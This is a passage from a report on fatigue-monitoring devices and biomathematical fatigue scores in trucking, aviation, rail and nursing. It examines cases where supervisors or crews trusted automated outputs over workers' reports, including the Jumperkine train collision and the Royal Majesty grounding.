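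None of the 12 Australian companies reported disciplining a driver for being tired, but several drivers lost their jobs for interfering with the equipment, for instance by covering the camera. One company treated this as tampering with a safety device. About a third of the companies had at least one driver leave over the technology, although one of those drivers later came back because he felt safer with it. Firing drivers for covering a camera may reduce tampering, or drivers may learn to do it in ways that look accidental and are hard to punish, such as leaving a cap on the dashboard.

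Mike Lenné of Seeing Machines writes that drivers must be able to say they are unfit to continue without fear of the consequences. A promise not to punish drivers for alarms removes only part of that fear if a driver who stops still loses the night's pay.

### Whether supervisors trust and workers distrust

In the Canadian trial, both fleet managers supported the system, and one planned to adopt it. The five drivers who answered the survey rated it fairly effective, but said that it had not changed their habits, encouraged breaks or improved safety, and that they would not recommend it. These responses could suggest that supervisors trust these systems too much and workers too little.

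However, drivers heard all 88 fatigue alarms, while managers heard only about events that had passed review. Drivers could reasonably think the device was nearly always wrong, and managers that it was nearly always right. Review makes the alarms more useful to managers, but it also hides from them how often the device disturbs drivers with false alarms. Sending managers a weekly count of rejected alarms for each truck would be an easy way to reduce this difference in what the two groups know.

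Other cases do not fit this pattern. Drivers at the Australian companies were mostly enthusiastic, and some said the devices should be compulsory. A few branch managers there had dismissed the system as rubbish until they saw the first videos. A technical executive told EU-OSHA that some employers regard the headband as an investment with no return. The American focus groups included only operators, so they provide no evidence of whether supervisors felt differently.

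People's trust in the device seems to depend more on what they have seen it do than on their rank. Video of a colleague falling asleep at the wheel won over sceptical drivers and supervisors, and false alarms put drivers off. Both kinds of experience involve alarms. People rarely see the device fail to detect fatigue, so they have little chance to learn how far to trust it when it is silent.

### Other changes at the same time

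A company that buys fatigue cameras usually changes other things too. The Australian freight company introduced new information on fatigue and health in 2011, the year the silent recording began. Once it had the data, it also counselled individual drivers and adjusted crews and rosters. These changes may have reduced fatigue by themselves, and their effect would have been largest in the later periods. When two or more causes change together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects, a problem researchers call confounding.

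Changing rosters could substantially reduce fatigue events on its own. At the four companies in *Fatigue among heavy vehicle drivers*, 63 per cent of fatigue events occurred between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. If those companies moved half of their night driving to the daytime, events might fall by up to a third without any alarms. Adjusting for hours driven would not correct for this, because the hours would be the same. One company in the Australian interviews moved a driver's start from 4 a.m. to 6 a.m. after repeated high readings. The device helped by revealing the problem, but the improvement came from the extra sleep.

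The broader literature does not help separate these effects. Sprajcer and colleagues found that only five of the 231 documents in their review evaluated a whole fatigue-management programme. Only one of the five reported objective measurements from before and after the programme began. It covered professional drivers in North America, who slept more and had fewer safety events afterwards, but the programme combined several interventions.

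Randomly assigning whole sites would be a better design. In another of the five studies, researchers randomly assigned Australian fire stations to receive a fatigue programme or nothing extra, though they measured only what firefighters reported about themselves. A trucking company could give every depot the same training and roster rules, then choose at random which depots switched on the alarms first, while the rest recorded silently for a few months. This is ethically awkward, because someone might watch a driver fall asleep on video and do nothing. One Australian company abandoned its silent trial after two weeks for roughly that reason.

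### Disagreements that nobody recorded

None of these studies counted how often the device and the worker disagreed, or how often each was right. The closest evidence is anecdotal. One manager in the Australian interviews described drivers who flatly denied falling asleep until they saw the footage, which fits the laboratory finding that people woken soon after dozing off tend to deny having slept. In the case of the miner who slept in an EEG cap that gave no alarm, the device was wrong.

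Shetty and Kohorst had drivers rate their own sleepiness and wear wristbands that tracked their sleep. Software used the sleep data to calculate an alertness score. The drivers gave ratings only at the start and end of each shift, so the study doesn't show how sleepy they felt when an alarm sounded. The researchers could compare the camera with the wristband score during six fatigue events. In four of them, the score was in its green zone, indicating an alert driver, even though the driver's eyes were closing. A supervisor looking only at the score would have cleared those drivers, but six events are far too few to judge either device.

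Fleets could collect the missing information cheaply by asking drivers to rate their sleepiness after each alarm, once parked, and at the end of a random sample of trips without alarms. The supervisor would then log what the driver reported, what the device showed and what the supervisor decided. The trips without alarms matter most because they would include drivers who felt exhausted when the device showed nothing wrong. The ratings would have to stay out of disciplinary files, or drivers would soon learn to rate themselves as alert even when they were tired.

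## Workers' accounts and records of overruled fatigue reports

Airlines keep better records than trucking fleets of what happens when a worker reports being too tired. A pilot who is too tired to fly normally files a fatigue report, which the airline may accept or reject. These decisions, and pilots' complaints about them, are the most direct evidence of companies overruling workers, but few of the accounts mention software.

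### What airlines told British pilots

The clearest case of software being used against a worker's report is still Whale's account of airlines citing a fatigue model to BALPA members who had reported fatigue. One reply, which Whale calls "more sinister", was that the pilot must be managing their rest badly.

The reasoning behind that reply is that the roster is not fatiguing, so a fatigued pilot must have done something off duty to cause the fatigue. That follows only if the model is right about the roster and the pilot responds to it like the average person the model describes. Otherwise, the pilot may have a medical condition or a young child at home, to use two of Whale's examples, or the model may have underestimated how tiring the roster is for everybody. An airline that reasons this way will also struggle to discover that its model is wrong, because it attributes each report that contradicts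 the model to the pilot's habits.

Pilots can't easily check the model. Whale writes that developers adjust the basic sleep model for factors such as the number of flights in a day, and are generally reluctant to share the adjustments or the data behind them. Some developers, including SAFTE-FAST's, have published tests, but these would not show a pilot how the airline's version calculated the score for a particular roster.

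The account is second-hand and undated, names no airline and includes no airline's response, and BALPA has an interest in publicising bad treatment of its members. However, Whale is a modeller and accepts that software can estimate fatigue across a whole season's schedule, so the union is not objecting to the software as such. IATA's *Uses and limitations of biomathematical fatigue models* (2025), guidance from the airlines' trade body, also describes planning uses, such as arranging crew rest on ultra-long flights. The account is good evidence that some airlines have given this reply, though it gives little indication of how many. It also leaves unclear whether the pilots went on to fly.

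### Confidential reports from Britain and Australia

A British pilot's report to CHIRP, a charity that takes confidential safety reports from aviation staff, had a better outcome. The pilot had flown ten trips in recent months with only two days off between them, and had filed a safety report with the airline. According to CHIRP's *Air Transport Edition ATFB 157* (2026), the airline replied that such reports had helped it change its rosters and crews would get more days off after certain trips. CHIRP agreed that the change addressed the main concerns.

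This conflicts with the idea that airlines simply dismiss fatigue reports, but CHIRP had received several reports from flight crew at the same airline, and the pilot was complaining about months of rosters. An airline can take several months to fix a roster, whereas a pilot who reports fatigue two hours before departure may force the airline to delay the flight.

An Australian dispute concerns a decision of that more urgent kind, whether a pilot works beyond the rostered hours when the airline asks. ATSB's *Part 121 operator Fatigue Risk Management System ruleset revision*, published in December 2025 through the confidential scheme REPCON, contains a complaint about proposed changes to the rules for these requests. The reporter says that pilots could accept or decline as they judged best under the old rules, but that the proposed rules would let the airline assume they would accept unless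 they declared themselves unfit for duty, which might mean taking sick leave.

The airline replied that pilots would still assess their own fitness, and that anyone who declined would only have to notify the scheduling team and would not have to use sick leave. It said the old wording had not separated pilots who declined because of fatigue from those who had other plans, which made the data useless for monitoring fatigue. That is a fair point, but a pilot who could once decline without giving a reason would now have to claim fatigue, and some may find that harder. Australia's aviation regulator was satisfied with the change and said it did not affect the captain's legal authority.

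Neither case involved a fatigue score. The case in these schemes closest to BALPA's account is the one in which the Australian rail operator answered a complaint about short rest by citing FAID scores. We can't tell from a few published cases how common such replies are, because people with a grievance are more likely to write in and CHIRP publishes only some of the reports it receives.

### The Indian rejection figures

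Business Today (2026) published figures for India in 2025 from the Safety Matters Foundation, a campaign group founded by the commercial pilot Amit Singh. The last two columns below are calculated from the number of pilots at each airline.

| Airline | Fatigue reports | Rejected | Share rejected | Reports per 100 pilots | Accepted reports per 100 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiGo | 8,721 | 8,449 | 96.9% | 172 | 5 |
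| Air India | 1,578 | 860 | 54.5% | 25 | 11 |
| Air India Express | 278 | 0 | 0% | 17 | 17 |

Singh argues that pilots at all three airlines have the same training pipeline, medical standards and regulator, so the differences probably reflect how the airlines handle reports. This is partly persuasive, because it is hard to believe that nearly every report at one airline was unfounded and every report at another was sound.

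IndiGo received about seven times as many reports per pilot as Air India and ten times as many as Air India Express, which complicates the comparison of rejection rates. IndiGo may make reporting so easy that it receives many minor complaints, or it may count things that the other airlines do not. Air India Express may have accepted every report partly because its pilots report only when they are sure of being believed. Accepted reports per pilot vary by a factor of about three, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the difference in rejection rates.

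The data also have limitations. Business Today includes no reply from the airlines, and the group that supplied the figures campaigns on pilot fatigue. The Tribune's *Aviation watchdog DGCA tightens measures to tackle pilot fatigue* quotes a source who said that India's regulator, the DGCA, received no fatigue reports from airlines for many months in 2025. The airlines may have filed the missing reports later, but the totals could be incomplete.

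ALPA India, a pilots' association, also complains of an "alarmingly low" acceptance rate for fatigue reports, citing information obtained under India's right-to-information law. Gajara (2026) reports in *Pilots' Body Demand Regular Crew Fatigue Data From Airlines* that the association wants the regulator to publish each airline's rate every quarter. That would let outsiders check the figures without relying on a campaign group or a union.

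Some pilots whose fatigue reports were rejected may not have flown. Since September 2024, Air India has initially marked a fatigue report as sick leave, and the absence stays marked that way if its fatigue committee rejects the report. So the committee apparently decides how to classify an absence that has already happened, and many of the 860 pilots may have stayed at home. Business Today describes no procedure for IndiGo, whose rejected reports could include some from pilots who flew anyway, some from pilots who did not fly, and some filed after landing.

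### Whether software played a part in the rejections

Nothing published about these figures shows that it did. The most suggestive detail is a column heading in IndiGo's submission to the regulator, "Fatigue Reports Rejected (Perceived)". Singh thinks this means the airline considers the fatigue imaginary. It might instead mean that the pilots felt tired but the airline found nothing in their rosters to explain it. In that case IndiGo must have compared the reports with something, which could have been a model's score, the legal limits on duty hours or a manager's opinion.

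Telangana Today reports that Air India added the Boeing Alertness Model to its rostering system to stop the system from publishing fatiguing rosters. If the model works as intended, every roster that a pilot complains about has already passed it, and a committee could easily treat that as an answer to the complaint. There is no evidence that Air India's committee does so. Another union, the Indian Pilots Guild, has complained about automated rostering causing fatigue, not about software judging who is fatigued. According to Jetline International's *Air India Pilots' Union Highlights Fatigue Issues, Calls for Minimized Flight Gaps*, the Guild said that the rostering left Airbus A320 pilots waiting for long periods between flights at airports without proper places to rest.

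There is weak evidence that IndiGo did not use software to judge fatigue reports. In 2023 the airline planned a trial of a fatigue tool from the French company Thales, with devices at four airports and optional smartwatches and cameras. According to an internal memo quoted by ThePrint, the trial did not replace the existing process and pilots had to continue reporting fatigue. Zee Business' *IndiGo to use smartwatches in pilot fatigue trial* adds that the airline would analyse the data anonymously, so it could not have used the readings to reject a particular pilot's report. IndiGo, which has the highest rejection rate, may have changed its methods by 2025, but it is not known to have used software to judge reports.

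A shortage of pilots is a simpler explanation. The Wire's *Two pilots dead in 48 hours* (2026) reports that when the government announced longer rest periods, Indian airlines warned that they would need 10 to 20 per cent more pilots and have to cancel a fifth of their flights. IndiGo cancelled more than 4,500 flights in December 2025 after failing to plan for the new limits. An airline with so few spare pilots has a strong motive to reject fatigue reports, regardless of what a model predicts.

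The Indian figures are therefore evidence that airlines overrule fatigue reports, but little evidence either way about over-reliance on software. Airlines' quarterly returns to the DGCA may provide better evidence, because in November 2025 the regulator told airlines to include their reasons for rejecting reports, according to The Tribune. Software is involved if airlines often cite a roster score, but probably not if they cite duty limits or give no real reason.

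### Nurses and automated risk scores

Hospitals provide a more detailed example of a supervisor siding with software. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a patient whom the hospital's computer system had flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis, which makes so much fluid dangerous, but the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient received a slower infusion only after a doctor stepped in.

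The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,000 American nurses in 2024. Among those whose employers used software to score how ill patients were, about two-thirds said the scores did not match their own assessments. The union campaigns against such systems, and its members may have been more likely to answer if they had a complaint. A mismatch could also be the nurse's error rather than the software's. Hospitals say the technology makes nurses more efficient and eases burnout and staff shortages. A rule that makes staff act on every sepsis alert can also save a patient whose symptoms a busy nurse has missed.

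Hart had two advantages over most tired pilots. He could point to a fact that anyone could verify, and a doctor nearby had the authority to overrule both the protocol and the supervisor. A pilot who says "I am exhausted" is making a claim that is harder to verify, though "I have been awake since seven" is closer to the kind of fact Hart had. The parallel is also only partial because Hart was assessing somebody else, so nobody could suspect him of wanting the night off.

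### How rejection discourages later reports

At Air India, a rejected fatigue report uses up sick leave, which gives pilots a reason not to file one. A narrow-body pilot has six sick days a year, and Singh told Business Today that two or three rejected reports would use them up, which implies that each rejection takes two or three days. At the 2025 rejection rate, a pilot filing a report could expect to lose 1.1 to 1.6 days of sick leave. After several rejections, a pilot who catches flu in December may have none left. Singh says that pilots learn this and file fewer reports.

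Shakti Lumba, who ran flight operations at IndiGo until 2010, told The Wire that airlines also take lucrative international flights away from pilots who report fatigue, give them bad rosters and label them "undependable". Lumba left the airline long before the 2025 figures, so his account may be out of date or second-hand. But the practices he describes would be hard to prove from outside, since an airline can always give another reason for a bad roster. Indian rules already require a non-punitive policy on fatigue reports, according to The Pioneer's *DGCA sticks to June 1 deadline for revised flight duty norms*.

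The worry extends beyond India. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an ATSB survey in which Australian airline pilots said they had been too fatigued to fly and believed management frowned on their fatigue reports. Most pilots in the survey also said they were well rested at the end of their last duty, so the survey evidently reached more than exhausted, aggrieved pilots.

An airline can discourage reports without rejecting them. One pilot told CHIRP that the company's reporting app kept losing safety reports and showed others as closed without feedback. The pilot had lost confidence in the entire system. The airline said it sends feedback on every report and offered to talk to the pilot, who declined.

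None of these sources gives the number of reports before and after an airline changed how it treats them. In the Indian figures, the airline that rejected the most reports also received the most per pilot, which seems to contradict the idea that rejections discourage reporting. That comparison is weak, because a large number of reports could itself cause a high rejection rate. It would be more useful to compare Air India's reports before and after September 2024, or to see whether individual pilots report less often after a rejection than after an acceptance.

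If rejection does stop pilots from reporting fatigue, the airline also loses information that could correct its model. In the SAFTE-FAST study, the software had flagged only 33 of the 157 planned duties that led to fatigue reports. If the airline had accepted those 33 reports and rejected the rest because the software found nothing wrong, anyone who later tested the software against accepted reports would conclude that it had caught every case of fatigue, when it had missed most of those reported.

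At that stage an auditor could still find the mistake by reading the rejected reports. But if pilots on unflagged duties then stopped reporting, the next year's file might hold only reports that agreed with the software. Reports would have fallen by almost four-fifths, and a manager might well credit the software with the improvement. A retired captain with 47 years of flying experience warned CHIRP's readers that it is a fallacy to conclude from zero reports that safety is working.

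Airlines could limit the damage by keeping rejected reports in the data they use to test the model, and by recording whether the pilot was tired separately from whether the roster was the cause. A pilot kept awake by a sick child may be too tired to fly even if the roster is not at fault, and marking the report only as "rejected" hides that. Letting people who did not build the roster read the reports would also help. The Australian airline in the dispute over pilots' discretion says that pilots and their association sit on its fatigue committee and can see individual reports. India's draft guidelines would include a line pilot in each airline's fatigue group, alongside crew schedulers and network planners. According to The Week's *Air India pilots body urges DGCA to defer circular on FRMS* (2025), an association of Air India pilots wants at least half the seats.

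## Investigations in which an automated output was trusted

Accident investigators can obtain phone logs, roster scores and recorded calls, and check them against what people remember. Their reports therefore describe what an automated system showed, what people nearby knew and who decided to carry on, and do so more fully than a union's complaint.

### The Jumperkine collision

At about two in the morning on 24 December 2019, a Pacific National freight train passed a red signal at Jumperkine, near Perth in Western Australia, and hit the back of a stationary grain train. Grain from the wrecked rear wagon filled the cab and suffocated the driver, who was working alone. The ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* (2024), the final report of investigation RO-2019-022, reconstructs the driver's shift.

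The driver had finished the previous night's work at 03:37 on 23 December and rested in barracks at Merredin. Phone records show the driver was awake by 08:44 and used the phone on and off for the rest of the day. The ATSB estimated the driver had probably slept five to six hours in the 24 hours before the collision. The driver's partner said the driver had seemed very tired for weeks and had taken a sick day on 21 December only because of the tiredness. The company's records contained no reason for the sick day.

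Shortly after eight that evening, a planner phoned to move the driver from a late-running train to the one that later crashed. The driver said they were happy to wait for the late train. The planner said that nobody else was available and asked if the change was okay. The driver replied, "not really, but anyhow I'll take it".

The ATSB thought the driver might have wanted more rest, but more time in barracks would also have brought a little extra pay, and the driver gave no reason.

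Pacific National's rostering system used FAID, which predicted a peak score of 56 for the shift. The company's limit for a driver working alone on a main line was 80, with a warning level of 60. The company told the ATSB that its rostering staff were unlikely to identify a fatigue problem unless a score exceeded a limit. Its procedures did not require the planner to ask how the driver had slept.

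The ATSB concluded that fatigue almost certainly contributed to the driver missing the signals. It could not establish that the roster had added to that fatigue beyond the effect of working at 2 a.m. It also found that Pacific National had never analysed whether drivers were rested enough on rosters within its limits of 80 for lone drivers and 100 for other crews, but it listed this as a factor that increased risk, not as a cause of the collision.

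The case suggests how a company can over-rely on a score that nobody mentions. The low score gave the planner no reason to ask questions, even when the driver sounded reluctant. However, nobody told the driver that 56 meant they were fit, and the case does not prove that trust in a score caused a death.

The planner needed to know how the driver had slept, and a stricter limit would probably not have helped. The score of 56 was also below the limit of about 60 from the American test of FAID against accident records. A limit low enough to flag this shift would also have flagged a lot of ordinary night work, since even a week of nine-to-five days scores 41.

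Pacific National had a questionnaire for assessing drivers who might be tired. Staff had to use it when a score exceeded the limit, when a driver felt fatigued or when a colleague was worried. The company's records for the Kalgoorlie–Perth line from late 2017 to 2019 contain 47 of these assessments, all prompted by drowsiness cameras in company cars. Across the company, employees had reported fatigue only 15 times in five years. The cameras led to checks that people were not asking for, which is a point in favour of devices.

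The questionnaire might not have stopped this driver anyway. It rated a short sleep as amber, and only a red answer barred someone from driving alone. To be barred, the driver would have had to say they felt tired or had slept badly.

### The alarms in the cab and the control room

The locomotive also had a vigilance device, which Pacific National listed among its protections against fatigue. If the driver touched no controls for 40 seconds, a light came on. After another ten seconds an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the device would stop the train. The driver could reset it by pressing a button.

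The driver kept pressing the button until 19 seconds before the train passed the red signal. Pressing it was their only recorded action for about six minutes, although they had passed a yellow signal and a sign warning of a speed restriction. The ATSB compared their condition to "driving without awareness", in which a person sits upright with open eyes but does not take in the road or track. In this state, people can press a familiar button without thinking. An eyelid camera might have missed it too, although the research the ATSB cites links the state to changes in blinking.

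Early in the trip the driver usually pressed the button when the light came on, but in the last 35 minutes they mostly waited for the sound. The locomotive's recorder stored these delays, which were a clue to the driver's state, but the vigilance device was not designed to act on them. The ATSB suggests that future devices could do so.

Pacific National already had reason to doubt the device. In August 2019, another of its drivers had passed a red signal while probably asleep and kept acknowledging the device's alerts. The company's investigators recommended changes, including drowsiness detection in locomotives, but none were in place on its trains by December.

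One automated alarm did work that night. It sounded in the control room about a second after the train passed the red signal, but the controller did not call the driver for another 42 seconds. By then, the driver had braked hard and the collision was five seconds away. Maintenance work and equipment faults could also set off this alarm, so controllers typically checked whether it was genuine before they acted. The ATSB calculated that the train would probably have stopped in time if the driver had applied the emergency brake immediately after passing the signal. Too little trust in this alarm may therefore have been part of the problem at Jumperkine, along with over-reliance on the absence of an alarm.

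A second person in the cab might have noticed the signals. Pacific National had studied its safety record and found no extra danger in using lone drivers, but it had wrongly counted four lone-driver incidents as involving two-person crews. After correction, the figures showed that lone drivers in Western Australia and South Australia had passed 3.8 red signals per million kilometres, compared with 0.7 for larger crews. The lone drivers' rate is based on only six incidents, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

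After the collision, the company put a second person in the cab between midnight and 6 am on its driver-only trains on this line and another in South Australia. It later tried a wearable fatigue monitor (ATSB, *Pacific National use of FAID*) and a reaction-time test on a tablet (ATSB, 2024), but judged neither reliable enough to adopt more widely. The ATSB gives no error rates for either, so it is hard to tell how strict that judgement was.

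### How 80 became a pass mark

FAID is a tool for comparing rosters. Its instructions told each operator to set its own limit after assessing the risks of the job, but the software defaulted to 80 if the operator set none. That number came from research on people who stayed awake continuously. ITSR explains that someone awake for 21 to 22 hours since eight in the morning performs about as badly as someone over a blood-alcohol limit of 0.05 per cent. The research matched this impairment to a score of 80.

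The developers wrote that scores below 80 were generally consistent with a safe system of work and scores above 100 with an unsafe one, and that the safety of scores in between depended on the job. ITSR found that many railways had simply adopted these general statements as limits. It objected that shift workers usually lose some sleep each day over many days, which affects people differently from one long stretch awake. It also thought there was only weak evidence connecting scores of 80 and 100 to safety.

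Drew Dawson, a sleep researcher who co-wrote the study comparing fatigue with alcohol, was blunter in a 2017 passage that the ATSB quotes. He and his colleagues call the thresholds "guesstimates" and say that building them into software made them look more solid than they were. Other industries then copied them from the railways with little discussion. Companies and regulators often felt that an existing expert threshold would be easier to defend legally than their own assessment. This supports the theory that people follow a score partly to protect themselves from blame, though it is an observation by experienced researchers, not a measurement.

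A pass mark of 80 permits other tiring rosters besides endless night shifts from 23:30. ITSR calculated that somebody could start work at 05:45 every day indefinitely, or work from 19:30 to 03:30 every night, and never reach 80. ITSR also warned that scores might bunch just below a limit. That does not seem to have happened at Pacific National's Perth depot. Of 428 main-line shifts by lone drivers between October and December 2019, one scored above 80 and another 12 scored above 70. However, a limit that flags so few shifts will hardly ever prompt anyone to ask a driver about sleep.

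Regulators had been warning for years against relying too heavily on fatigue scores. In July 2010, ITSR told railways that a score below 80 did not mean that a person was unimpaired, and that a score alone should not decide whether a situation needed a risk assessment. ITSR's *Use of bio-mathematical models of human fatigue* (2011) reported that the American accident study's findings were consistent with the warning about scores below 80.

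In January 2013, a Pacific National train passed several signals at danger at Hurlstone Park in New South Wales. The ATSB found that the company's fatigue management was "over-reliant" on a model to predict individuals' fatigue. The company replied that its bulk rail division would consider the appropriate use of such tools. The ATSB accepts that Pacific National improved its fatigue management after 2013. But when investigators asked about Jumperkine, the company had no records of how it had set its limits or whether it had tested them.

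British railways also came to treat a description of common practice as a standard. ORR's *Benefits and limitations of fatigue risk assessment tools* explains that a 2008 report gave "indicative threshold" values for the Fatigue and Risk Index, the roster model published by HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. The values reflected what most rail companies in a survey could achieve at the time. A company that met them was therefore about as good as its competitors, but its staff could still be very tired. HSE withdrew the index from its website in June 2021, partly because it ran on an outdated version of Excel. HSE also wanted a design that made the index's limits clearer, and some people had misused the index to justify work patterns that clearly needed improvement.

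ORR adds that trusting a model alone can restrict work unnecessarily. A pass mark can wrongly fail a roster as well as wrongly pass one, though a company has a financial reason to notice the wrongly failed rosters first.

### A low score after a quiet week

The most specific warning about FAID came from an air accident. On 18 November 2009, an air ambulance flying from Samoa to Australia tried to refuel at Norfolk Island, in the Pacific. According to ATSB's *Media statement*, low cloud prevented the crew from landing on four attempts, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to reach another airport. The crew ditched in the sea, and boats rescued all six people on board.

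The ATSB reopened its investigation in 2014 after criticism of its original report, and published new findings in November 2017 (AO-2014-190). ATSB (2017) found that the operator, Pel-Air, had put too much weight on the scores from its roster model and lacked the expertise to understand the model's limitations. Pel-Air also had too few other controls on the timing and length of duty, rest and standby.

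A person who has hardly worked in the previous seven days starts with a low score in the FAID software. *ATSB investigation report findings on use of bio-mathematical models of human fatigue* (2017), a notice from Australia's national rail regulator, ONRSR, quotes the ATSB's conclusion that FAID will then underestimate fatigue on the next duty, at times significantly. Air-ambulance crews are especially exposed to this error if they spend days on standby before a long night flight.

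FAID's guidance material had not explained this limitation. ATSB's *Guidance information on the limitations of FAID* summarises a warning that FAID's maker, InterDynamics, published on its website in October 2017. The company described the seven-day total as a strength for judging runs of night shifts, but a weakness for intermittent work or work straight after a long break. It pointed users to another of its models for those cases and said it would send the warning to all new licence holders.

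ITSR had described the same problem with first night shifts seven years earlier, in its 2010 alert. A company that already had the software could easily have missed both documents and kept treating a low score as reassuring.

Two years before the Jumperkine collision, ONRSR told railways in its notice that they could not rely on models alone to manage fatigue. FAID's treatment of time off may also have mattered at Jumperkine. FAID counts every hour away from work as a chance to recover, so the sick day that the driver took because of exhaustion would have lowered their later scores. The ATSB does not calculate by how much, and the day off may have done the driver some good. But a supervisor who knew why the driver had called in sick would have had more reason to worry two days later.

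It is hard to tell how much fatigue contributed to the Norfolk Island ditching. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a review of the original investigation found that poor data collection had hindered the analysis of crew fatigue. The findings about Pel-Air and FAID are better evidence of a weak system than of what caused this accident.

### The Royal Majesty

Before the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995, people on board told the officer in charge what they could see, but he continued to follow a screen. Fatigue was not a factor, as he had slept about seven hours and taken a two-hour nap before his watch. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) describes the case, drawing on the crew's testimony to the Board and the Coast Guard.

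The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came partly loose. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The estimate left out the wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen behind the main console. All the officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the wrong position, and the map on the main console showed the ship exactly where it should have been.

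The officers had two apparent checks on the map, but neither was independent of it. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, using the position from the same GPS receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS had failed, both positions were estimated from the same speed and heading, so they agreed almost perfectly.

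On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time and place he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 nautical miles to the west. He could not confirm it by eye because of the glare from the setting sun, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at eight. About half an hour later, a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights were on the island of Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes were normally too far away to see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed it. The captain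 looked at the map and left the bridge. A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again took no action. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the company's training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course.

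This is stronger evidence of commission error than Jumperkine, because contrary information reached the person in charge several times. It also complicates Skitka's conclusion that people follow wrong directives because they fail to look at other sources. The lookouts told the second officer about the lights, so he did not have to look for them. But they reported only lights and the colour of the water, and he may not have worked out what these implied about the ship's position. By contrast, a driver who says "I am too tired" gives a supervisor the conclusion as well as the evidence.

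Trust only partly explains the second officer's behaviour. He had joined the company six weeks earlier and had never served on a ship with this kind of bridge. He also gave the captain false information, which led the captain to share his mistake. Similarly, a manager who hears from a supervisor that "the driver is fine" may not know whether the supervisor asked the driver or just checked the fatigue score.

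More automation might have prevented the grounding. The crew usually set an alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the ship, but on this voyage someone had left it at zero. The usual setting might have warned them up to 40 minutes earlier. The ship's Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB recommended that integrated bridge systems compare separate position receivers automatically. The ATSB likewise encouraged railways to develop technology to stop a train after its driver missed a signal. Both agencies still wanted people to check the automation.

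### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Once we know that the driver at Jumperkine died, "not really" sounds like a plea for rest. To a planner who hears drivers complain about late trains every night, it may have sounded like another complaint. The ATSB was careful not to treat it as a fatigue report. The NTSB was less restrained, and listed several things the second officer should have done. Most of its criticisms seem fair, because the captain's standing orders already required the second officer to report a missing buoy. But he did not know that the red lights would matter more than everything else he heard about that night.

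Investigators can also be influenced by the theories of their day. The NTSB cited research by Mosier and Skitka when explaining why the officers had believed the map. The Royal Majesty case therefore illustrates automation bias well but is not a fully independent test of it.

Selection is a more serious problem, because investigators study accidents and so see the tired drivers whom a device missed but not the ones it stopped. Suppose that 1,000 dangerously tired drivers start a shift over several years, and that one in 100 of those who carry on will crash. A device detects 800 of the drivers, who all stop, and two of the 200 it misses crash. Investigators would find that the device gave no warning before either crash and might conclude that it was useless, although there would have been ten crashes without it.

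These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen with any safety measure that works most of the time. A few crashes in which a device gave no warning can show how a particular failure occurs, which may be enough to justify fixing it, but they cannot show that a company would be safer without the device.

Accident investigations can also miss over-reliance that caused no accident. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, so officers could have neglected to check the Loran-C on many earlier voyages without anyone finding out. On Australian railways, no other collision between heavy trains from July 2015 to June 2020 followed a missed red signal. If supervisors often send out exhausted drivers because of a low fatigue score, almost none of those decisions will appear in an accident report.

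None of these investigations involved a supervisor who used a fatigue camera or headband to overrule a tired worker. The vigilance device at Jumperkine comes closest to a fatigue device, but it only tested whether the driver could press a button, and there is no record of anyone citing the lack of an alarm to argue with the driver. The absence of such cases here is weak evidence that they are rare, because an investigator might not learn of a disagreement that nobody wrote down, especially if the worker died.

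Investigators could learn more by comparing each accident shift with ordinary shifts. Pacific National gave the ATSB the scores for all 428 of the depot's driver-only main-line shifts, and 359 of those shifts scored 60 or below, as did the one that ended in the accident at Jumperkine. If the ATSB had also known how those drivers had slept, it could have estimated how often a driver with a low score was tired, but the company had not collected that information.

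## Arguments and legal rules on who should decide

At Jumperkine, the planner, the driver or a higher fatigue score could have kept the driver in barracks that night, but no rule made the driver's "not really" count. A company has to decide in advance who can stop a shift and who can overrule a stop. The choice depends partly on how accurate each source is, and partly on who is exposed to the danger and who loses money when a truck is idle.

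### Facts that only a person has

The simplest reason to keep people in the decision is that they have information the software lacks, such as when they woke up or that a child is ill. In its global report *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025), the ILO, the UN's labour agency, accepts that real-time monitoring can improve risk assessment, but writes that digital tools must "complement - not replace - human judgement". It also wants workers involved at every stage, from design to monitoring.

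Tired workers mostly underestimate their fatigue, so their misjudgment is a better argument against letting drivers cancel alarms than against believing a driver who reports being exhausted.

A better objection is that the worker could type the facts into the software and let it decide. Software would probably weigh common facts, such as five hours of sleep and sixteen hours awake, more consistently than a supervisor at the end of a shift, and its decisions on them may well be better. But no form can cover everything, and a driver who has started a new medicine or is losing sleep to building work next door needs a person to tell.

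### Whether people catch a system's mistakes

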